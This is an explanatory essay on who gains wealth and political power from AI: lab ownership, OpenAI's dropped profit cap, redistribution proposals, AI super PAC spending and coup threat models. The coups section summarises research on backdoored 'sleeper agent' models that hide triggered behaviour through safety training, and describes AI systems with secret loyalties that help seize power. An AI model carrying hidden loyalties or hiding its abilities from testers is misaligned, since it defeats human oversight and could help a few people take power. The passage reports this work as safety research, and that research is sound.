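Anyone can buy shares in the most valuable AI companies. When Hurun compiled its list, Nvidia had passed $5 trillion and Alphabet, Google's parent, had passed $4 trillion. Among the private labs, Anthropic was worth $380 billion and OpenAI reached $852 billion in March. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* puts the seven largest technology companies at about 35 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a saver with $10,000 in a fund that follows the index has about $3,500 in those seven.

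This gives many people a stake in AI, but the stakes are very unequal. By the Federal Reserve's figures, a 10 per cent rise in share prices is worth about $2.4 million to the average household in the top 1 per cent and about $23,000 to the average household outside it. Most households in the bottom half would gain far less than $23,000, because their wealth is mostly in mortgaged homes.

Ordinary savers have had little access to the labs. In September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, about 64 per cent more than in March. Brett Adcock's fortune grew more than tenfold, to $16 billion, as his private robotics company, Figure AI, reached a valuation of $39 billion. Early owners make these gains before such companies list on the stock market. The share of AI's total gains that arose in private companies is hard to estimate,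 because the price of a listed company such as Alphabet also reflects its advertising business.

Shareholders of the large technology companies own part of the labs indirectly. According to AI Central, Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and has rights to its technology until 2032 and a share of its revenue until 2030. The two companies announced that percentage in October 2025, and OpenAI has raised more money since, so Microsoft's stake may now be smaller. In the first quarter of 2026, a stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings, and Alphabet recorded about $28.7 billion in AI-related gains. These gains came mostly from revaluing shares, and a lower valuation would reverse them.

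Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings obtained by The New York Times. If it still owned that much, Google would get back 14 cents of every dollar of profit it lost to Anthropic. Owning part of a rival weakens a company's incentive to race and to offer customers a better price, because the company loses less when the rival wins.

The same few companies own much of the computing capacity that AI needs. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. That total includes things other than data centres, such as Amazon's warehouses. Much of the money goes to Nvidia. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to 26 July, of which $89 billion came from data centres.

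A new lab that cannot afford its own data centre usually has to rent one from a company that competes with it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent computers to labs they have invested in, so part of their investment comes back to them as sales. This makes the labs' growth and the cloud companies' growth look more independent than they are.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is taking jobs comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers, and rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do. They compare jobs high and low in that ranking within the same firm, so that a bad year for one employer isn't mistaken for an effect of AI.

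*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) found that employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. The August 2026 update found that employment of the young group was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but its title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

A gap of 19 per cent can appear even if AI has eliminated far fewer than 19 per cent of these jobs. Suppose a group of firms employs 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If the first number falls to 95 and the second grows to 117, the gap is 19 per cent, although only five exposed jobs have gone. Some young people whom firms did not hire as programmers may have taken one of the other jobs instead, which would widen the gap without leaving anyone out of work.

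Remote work is a rival explanation, because many exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, are also easy to do from home. Beginners may learn less when they work remotely, and a company that doesn't need its staff in one office can hire abroad. Either would reduce junior hiring even without AI. The 2025 study still found the pattern when it left out occupations suited to remote work, and also when it left out technology firms. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could explain part of it.

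General labour statistics and the finances of young households do not settle the matter. The Tribune reports that American layoffs were little changed in September 2026, at 1.6 million, but a company can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off. Median wealth in households headed by someone under 35 fell by 23 per cent after inflation between 2022 and 2025, but CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S* attributes this mainly to smaller gains from business ownership.

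AI could also change who benefits from work without reducing the number of jobs. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) cites a study of customer support in which an AI assistant helped novices resolve 35 per cent more cases but did not change the best workers' results. In the paper's model, such tools make workers more equal but may increase overall inequality by moving income to the owners of data and computers. The model's calibration does not show which effect is larger. Average wages by occupation cannot show this either, because each occupation mixes tasks that AI changes in different ways.

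In the model, who gains depends largely on who controls the technology. Suppose a novice resolves 10 cases a day and an expert 20, and an AI tool adds 6 to each. The expert was worth twice as much as the novice and is now worth about 1.6 times as much. If many companies sell equally good tools, competition keeps the price low, and employers, workers and customers share the value of the extra cases. If one company has the only good tool, it can charge nearly all of that value, and most of the gain goes to its shareholders.

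## OpenAI's profit cap and other promises to share the gains

The shareholders of a successful AI lab normally keep its profits, however large they become. In 2019 OpenAI promised to cap its investors' returns and give everything above the cap to a non-profit with a mission to benefit all of humanity. It gave up the promise in October 2025.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up a company under the non-profit's control that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and expected to set lower caps for later ones (OpenAI, 2019). In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake eventually produced $3 billion, the non-profit would get the other $2 billion, but if it produced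 $500 million, the investor would keep it all.

Capping returns at 100 times the investment would hardly ever matter for an ordinary company, but OpenAI was planning for the possibility that it would build AGI and earn far more than it owed its investors and staff.

OpenAI negotiated a separate profit cap with each investor. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently referring to new investments. In 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects these changes, notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the reported increase.

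That rise would have made the cap mostly ineffective. At 20 per cent a year, a limit of 100 times the investment doubles in about four years and exceeds 3,800 times after twenty years. An investor still below the limit in 2025 would never reach it unless the stake grew faster than 20 per cent a year, which few investments do for long.

### Why OpenAI removed it

A cap deters investors most when they expect either an enormous success or a total loss. Suppose each dollar has a one in ten chance of becoming 30 dollars and is otherwise lost. Without a cap, it returns 3 dollars on average. With a cap of 6 times the investment, it returns 60 cents on average, so nobody should invest. Selling the shares more cheaply would not help, because the cap limits the return on each dollar whatever the share price. A rival with the same prospects and no cap would get the money.

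In a letter to employees in May 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. He said the capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong AGI companies. Google, Anthropic and xAI had no such cap.

Investors also set terms. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 reportedly won the right to ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring. OpenAI's spending since then suggests that it needed the money. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), summarising a report by The Information, says the company was on course to use up $45 billion in cash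 in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

Competition was probably not the only cause, since building AGI would have been expensive even without rivals. But Altman gave competition as a reason, and Anthropic did the same when it dropped its pledge to pause.

### The new owners and the conditions

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the owners after the change. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47 per cent. All now own ordinary shares with no limit on what they can earn. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, which pays off only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

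OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the non-profit's control, but the company dropped that part after talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have opposed the deal. Under the final terms, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When the directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the non-profit can veto the release of new models.

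These powers depend on the foundation's eight directors, seven of whom, including Altman, also joined the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and OpenAI promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. A director who votes to block a profitable model is therefore usually also a director of the company that wants to sell it.

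Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its original mission. A jury in Oakland sided with OpenAI on 18 May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to Next Wave Wire's *$965 Billion Moves the Needle for OpenAI's IPO Ambitions* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June.

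The foundation's percentage has probably fallen since the restructuring. According to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI's $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives as Wall Street Prepares* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026 at a pre-investment valuation of $730 billion. If the foundation received none of the new shares, its stake fell from 26 per cent to about 22.6 per cent. Two more rounds of the same relative size would reduce it to about 17 per cent. If the new shares are fairly priced, the foundation's stake doesn't lose value at the time of the sale, but the foundation will get a smaller part of any later growth.

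### What the foundation gave up

OpenAI never published the total of all its caps. Suppose investors and employees could have taken $1 trillion before the non-profit got anything. The table shows what the non-profit would receive if the company eventually paid out its whole value. It ignores the warrant and any new shares. The third column assumes the caps grew by 20 per cent a year for 15 years, to $15.4 trillion.

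| Value of the company | Old terms, fixed caps | Old terms, growing caps | 26 per cent stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | 0 | $130 billion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $5.2 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $84.6 trillion | $26 trillion |

If the caps are fixed, the old terms become better for the non-profit once the company is worth more than about $1.35 trillion, slightly less than the valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September 2026. If the caps grow, that threshold rises to nearly $21 trillion.

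The warrant narrows the gap a little. If it covered a tenth of the company (an invented figure), at a $20 trillion valuation the foundation could buy shares worth $2 trillion for $0.5 trillion, a gain of $1.5 trillion.

OpenAI argues that the foundation already has something valuable. OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and promises to begin with $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks. Money that prevents a disaster in 2027 may do more good than a far larger sum in 2045. The foundation's old claim might also have been worth nothing if the cap had kept OpenAI from raising enough capital.

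But the old claim could be worth more on average even if it was unlikely to pay out. If the company will be worth either $500 billion or $20 trillion, fixed caps give the non-profit more on average as long as the chance of the higher value is above about 1 per cent. Removing the caps could still have been the better choice if it made the $20 trillion value much more likely, by a factor of about 3.7 when the chance is small. With growing caps, the 26 per cent stake is worth more at both values. So whether the foundation gave up a fortune depends largely on whether the reported 20 per cent rise in the caps was real.

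The old promise also worked like insurance. A company worth $20 trillion is most plausible in a world where AI does much of the work people now do for a living, which is when they would most need a share of its profits. But split among everyone on Earth, $19 trillion would be a single payment of only about $2,300 each, and $5.2 trillion would be about $630.

The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent little of its wealth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which valued its shares and rights to shares at $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02 per cent of that sum. American law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation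 is not classed as a private foundation. It had only $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, and its giving has since sped up. By December 2026 it had approved up to $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that were extremely large relative to world economic output. If a company promised 20 per cent of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output (about $1.2 trillion) and then made a profit of $3 trillion in a year, it would owe $360 billion. No company has come close to that threshold, so the promise costs almost nothing to make today.

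OpenAI's cap cost investors little in 2019 for the same reason, and it cost them more as success came closer. The clause takes less from investors, who keep 80 per cent of the extra profit in this example, whereas a cap would leave them none. In the earlier example, a dollar invested might return 25 dollars instead of 30 if the company succeeded. That would still be a good investment, but an otherwise identical company that had not signed would be a better one. A signatory could also move profits into a company the promise does not cover, or ask to be released before any payment fell due.

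### Taxes and public ownership

Governments can redistribute the gains from AI without the companies' consent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main policies in a simple model. In the model, once AI can do all essential work, software is plentiful, while the chips and robots it runs on are scarce and earn nearly all income. A tax on the use of AI models (a token tax) could reduce inequality at first, but its effect would fade as software's share of income shrank. A tax on chips, robots and other capital would continue to reduce inequality.

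If that is right, AI labs' promises to share their profits may miss the gains from AI. Competition could push the price of using a model down towards the cost of running it, and the owners of chips and data centres would collect the gains instead. The argument is weaker if one lab has no close rivals, because it could keep its prices high.

The tax revenue could pay for a universal basic income, a regular and equal payment to everyone. Alternatively, the state could give everyone an equal share of capital, a policy economists call universal basic capital. Suppose one person receives 90 in capital income and another receives 10. A 30 per cent tax, with the revenue shared equally, leaves them with 78 and 22. Dividing 30 per cent of each person's capital equally between them gives the same result.

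A tax-funded basic income is easier to undo than shares in the capital. A new government can cut the tax, and Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. Shares grow with the capital, and a government would have to confiscate property to take them back. But shares stay widely held only if people can't sell them. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply to buyers who built up large stakes.

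Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan in which governments limit the total number of chips and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. Because companies would pay before building anything, the charge would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits. The limit would also slow AI development, so it could address the race as well as the division of the gains. However, several countries would have to agree to it.

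A public wealth fund holds shares on behalf of all citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one for the United States on 1 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). If such a fund had owned 5 per cent of OpenAI at its March value of $852 billion, each American's part would have been worth about $125. If OpenAI were worth $20 trillion, that part would be worth about $2,900. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help balance the budget.

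### Selling data together

People could also demand payment for what they contribute to AI. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and others negotiate as groups over the use of their work in AI systems. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition between sellers pushes its price towards zero.

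Suppose ten news agencies have nearly the same archive and a lab would pay $100 million for access to one of them. If the agencies compete, the price collapses, but if they bargain together, each can get up to $10 million. However, any of them could offer the lab a separate deal for $50 million, and the lab would no longer need the other nine.

An agreement that prevents this looks like price-fixing, so Vincent and colleagues ask competition authorities to declare such groups legal. They also want better ways to estimate how much a piece of data improves a model, because a group needs to know this to judge an offer. A lab could still use data it already has, or data from people outside the group.

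If labs pay people for their data, the money arrives early, whether or not anyone builds AGI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over pirated copies. However, the money goes only to people whose data a lab wants, and a lorry driver who loses his job to AI may have no such data to sell.

### Anthropic's new fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic promised 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, if its stockholders approve. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, those shares would be worth about $48 billion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund could support charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers harmed by AI.

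The board may add another 2 per cent of the shares for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline, but it can decide to add nothing. If each step compounds, a tenfold rise contains five full steps, and the fund could reach 15 per cent. If each step is half of the original baseline, the same rise contains 18 steps, and the fund could reach 41 per cent. The compounding version is more plausible, because under the other a 25-fold rise would take the fund above 100 per cent of the shares. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic had yet to disclose the baseline or how it would govern the fund.

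Anthropic also says that roughly 20 per cent of its shares will now serve the public good. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) points out that most of that comes from older promises. The founders pledged to donate 80 per cent of their shares, and the company matches shares that employees pledge. The new fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a later board may be able to change the fund's purpose unless the final terms prevent that.

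### Which promises could survive competition?

| Plan | Who must agree | What it pays, and when | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI and each investor | Everything above the caps, after extreme success | Investors who refuse the terms |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | OpenAI, its investors and two attorneys general | Grants, already under way | New share issues, a fall in the share price |
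| Windfall Clause | Each company that signs | Part of extreme profits, if they arrive | Shifted profits, release before payment |
| Capital tax and basic income | Legislatures, ideally in many countries | Regular cash, once the tax is law | Tax cuts, capital moving abroad |
| Public wealth fund | A legislature | Dividends, once the fund owns shares | A government that needs the money |
| Bargaining over data | Many producers and the competition authorities | Licence fees, soon | Members who sell alone, substitute data |
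| Anthropic's fund | Its board and stockholders | Grants or direct payments, once it exists | A later board |

The cap failed because it denied new investors the largest gains, which rivals offered in full. A fixed block of shares avoids this problem because investors can see how much of the company they are buying and keep all the growth on that part. The foundation's stake and Anthropic's 5 per cent should therefore both survive further fundraising, though new shares will dilute them. Founders' pledges are even less exposed to this competition because they cost investors nothing. But each of these plans gives the public a modest fraction of one company, chosen by the company or its founders.

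A law can demand more than a voluntary promise, because it applies to every company in the country and no lab loses investors to a domestic rival by obeying it. Countries would then compete with each other, since owners can move chips and profits abroad. One proposal in Growiec and colleagues' survey deals with this by making large companies hand over shares in proportion to their domestic sales. A lab that moved its data centres abroad would still owe shares based on its sales to American customers. Congress would still have to pass the law against the wishes of some of the richest companies in the world.

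## From wealth to political power

Some of the richest people in AI tried to influence the election of the Congress that would have to pass such a law. Two networks of campaign groups, one wanting lighter regulation of AI and the other stricter, spent at least $117 million on the American elections of November 2026. It is hard to find an election result that this money clearly changed. Several writers worry more about a later stage, when AI does most of the work and governments have less reason to listen to people whose labour and taxes they no longer need.

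### Two networks

Both networks work mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants one federal law on AI that would override stricter state laws, according to the spending tracker Citation Needed. The group says it supports regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*.

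By the end of March it had raised $75.5 million, almost all from four people, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The group's publicity used larger numbers. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* put the group's 2025 fundraising at more than $125 million, but its Federal Election Commission filing lists $50.3 million in receipts for that year. Pledges probably explain much of the difference, and they can fall through. Brockman dropped a planned gift of another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

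Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Public First's super PAC $1 million, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Anthropic (2026) says that nobody may use this money to influence any candidate's election. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, newspapers had assumed that the first $20 million would pay for campaign advertising, and Anthropic revealed the restriction only when a reporter asked.

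The restriction probably matters less than it seems. Tax law lets such a non-profit spend on elections as long as this is not its main activity, which usually means keeping it below half of total spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on educating the public, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections. It also no longer needs those donors' money to pay for the education.

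| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One federal law that overrides stricter state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

Both networks supported Democrats and Republicans, and their advertisements often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

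### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. One candidate, State Assembly member Alex Bores, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's law on AI transparency. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, although one of Palantir's founders helps to fund the group. Super PACs that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19 million to help him. Micah Lasher beat him by about 39 per cent to 35.

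Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives several reasons not to credit Leading the Future with Bores' defeat. Lasher had the support of the district's long-serving congressman and the state's governor, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him. Bores' chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 per cent on the day before the vote. He also narrowed the gap in the polls from nine points in April to four or fewer in May.

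So Bores was doing better after months of attacks than before them, but no one can know how he would have done without the advertisements. The attacks may have helped him by making him famous and attracting donors. They may also have cost him votes in a campaign that was going well for other reasons, and he lost by four points, which is close enough for those votes to have mattered.

Leading the Future did not gain an ally in Lasher either. In his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from the big AI companies, and he supports a national moratorium on building data centres. The fight also helped the other side raise money. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group said a week after the primary that it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers attributed to a backlash.

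### What the money bought

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races and Public First's won 59 per cent. These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance and eight who each have an even chance can expect 42 of the 48 to win, even if its money has no effect.

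Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, where money is most likely to affect the outcome in a safe district. Late in the general election campaign, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

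Even a candidate who wins may not do what the donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

The group may have cared less about Bores's seat than about deterring other politicians. It copied its strategy from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. If such a threat works, legislators don't introduce bills they otherwise would have, and election returns can't show that. The visible evidence from 2026 suggests the threat didn't work. Brown won a Senate seat again, and legislators who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California won seats in the House. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A better test would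 compare how many AI bills legislators facing dangerous primaries introduce with how many their safer colleagues do, before and after Bores lost.

The spending may still have been rational. Suppose a proposed law would lower the value of OpenAI by 1 per cent, or $14 billion at the price it was reportedly seeking in September. A $54 million campaign would pay for itself if it made the law 0.4 percentage points less likely to pass, an effect too small for any study of an election to detect. But an investor who owned 5 per cent of the company and paid for the whole campaign would need an effect of nearly 8 points to break even. Political spending is worth more to a person who owns more of an industry, so concentrated ownership encourages it.

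Money is also more useful for stopping laws than for passing them. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which studies money in politics, predicted that the spending would "pay off once the new Congress takes office", according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. He may be right, but the federal law that Leading the Future wants also needs 60 votes, and until Congress passes it the states can keep regulating.

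The industry paid for both sides of this argument, which probably limited what either could achieve, because a politician who angered one network could hope for help from the other. It also meant that both big networks favoured building advanced AI and disagreed about the rules. The Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates backed by the industry, spent only about $1.3 million on the contests listed in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Still, some of the safety money supported politicians AI companies would not find comfortable, such as Bores, who had proposed taxing AI use and shares in frontier labs and giving the proceeds to people who lost their jobs.

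### If governments no longer need people

Voters can still defeat a well-funded candidate. But Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments may, in the longer run, lose some of their reasons to care what voters want. Rulers have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, so even selfish rulers have had reasons to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

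Suppose educating a child costs $50,000 and raises the taxes she will pay over her life by $80,000. A ruler who cares only about revenue will pay for her schooling. If AI can do her future job better and for less, her education brings in no extra tax, and the same ruler saves money by ending it. A company has a similar reason to stop training junior staff.

Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the theory that oil and minerals can make a country's government worse. A government funded by oil needs wells, some engineers to run them and an army to guard them. It doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers, and it can pay its critics to keep quiet or put them in prison. AI could provide the same kind of income and also replace the engineers and soldiers. Drago and Laine therefore want technology that makes workers more productive without replacing them, stronger democratic institutions,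 and protection against AI disasters that does not depend on putting a few people in charge.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a wider process that can happen without anyone intending it. A company that waits for people to approve every decision loses customers to one that lets a faster AI decide. A government that does the same falls behind its rivals. Like the race between labs, this is a coordination failure. As wages shrink, companies also have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and the owners of AI can spend more on politics and the media.

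In Drago and Laine's account, a small elite still benefits from AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that even owners and rulers may lose control, because they also have to hand decisions to AI to keep up with each other. One objection is that people with obedient AI advisers could ask them to spot and help prevent this problem. That would help if people could act together on the advice, but an adviser to a single company might truthfully report that the trend is bad for everyone and that resisting it alone would bankrupt the company.

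### Coups with few accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster route to political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power by force have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government and failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems operated the weapons and ran the ministries, people plotting a coup would need far fewer others to obey them.

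A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at a lab could build a secret loyalty into an AI system, which would reach every army and ministry that bought it. Or a few people at the leading lab could keep its most powerful models to themselves and use them to hack, plan or design weapons at a level nobody else could match.

Models can already be trained to hide simple behaviours. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models that acted normally until a particular trigger appeared, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model that helped one person take over a country would need much greater abilities and would have to hide them from testers for much longer.

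Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as human soldiers can. They also want independent experts to check these systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest models so that no small group has sole access. The danger they warn of depends on how much governments automate. No country has yet handed its army or police over to machines, so legislatures still have time to decide which jobs must stay with people.

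### Oil states and pensioners

Norway is the usual counterexample to the comparison with oil. It began producing oil in 1971, saved much of the income in a public fund now worth roughly $2 trillion, and is still a democracy. However, Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and its government still needs nurses, engineers and taxpayers. Its history is good evidence that strong institutions can survive sudden wealth, but not that they would survive if most people's work became worthless.

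The Gulf monarchies come closer to that situation. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax, and foreigners do most of the work in its private sector. Yet the government gives its citizens free health care and secure public jobs. A ruler who can do without people's taxes may still look after them, to keep their loyalty or because he feels he should. But he may not let them keep political power. In May 2024 Kuwait's emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

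The foreign workers are harder for Drago and Laine to explain. Kuwait depends on their labour, but they have less power than the citizens, whose labour it could do without. Being useful does not give people much influence if an employer can replace them and send them home. It probably helps only when they can also organise, vote or refuse to work.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries which depended on oil exports were less democratic than similar countries. But those countries might have been autocracies even without the oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore compared each country with its own past, including the years before it had resource wealth, and found no general harm to democracy. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s,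 when many governments took over their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the money. A state that owned the AI industry would resemble a modern oil state. If private labs kept the profits, the government might still depend on taxes, and the danger would come from the owners' influence over the government. There is also better evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power than that it overthrows democracies. A country with working elections when AI arrives should therefore have better prospects than one without them.

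The right to vote does not depend on earning a wage. Pensioners no longer work, yet in many democracies politicians fear them more than they fear the young people whose taxes pay for the pensions. But people often won the vote partly because states needed them. Britain gave it to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. Keeping a right may be easier than winning one, because voters can punish a government that tries to remove it. They can do so only while officials count the votes honestly and the police and army accept the result, which is why the possibility of a coup matters so much to the wider argument.

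### How 272 specialists ranked the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

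The specialists rated only the risks they knew about. For each one they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming practical, cost-effective measures. These were the four risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
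|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The order of these four means very little, because the differences in severity are tiny and the estimates are uncertain. For power centralisation, the 95 per cent interval for the chance of catastrophe runs from about 12 to 25 per cent. "Catastrophe" also covers a wide range of events, from the collapse of democracy around the world to a financial loss of more than $100 billion, such as the one caused by Hurricane Katrina.

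The specialists expected practical measures to cut the danger from competition by more than half and the danger from concentrated power by about 40 per cent. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so the specialists may have had different ones in mind. One specialist thought power would stay concentrated because the companies developing AI are often also the best placed to profit from it.

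People who study a risk may also take it more seriously than others, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. When all the specialists chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, making it the second most common choice. Competitive dynamics was not among the top five. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts on a subject tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study is a useful record of what specialists feared in late 2025, but its percentages are not measured frequencies.

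### How influence makes harm cheaper

The specialists gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing harm. Saeri and colleagues point out that both can fail together, because a lab under pressure from rivals has a reason to take less care and to ask the government for weaker rules.

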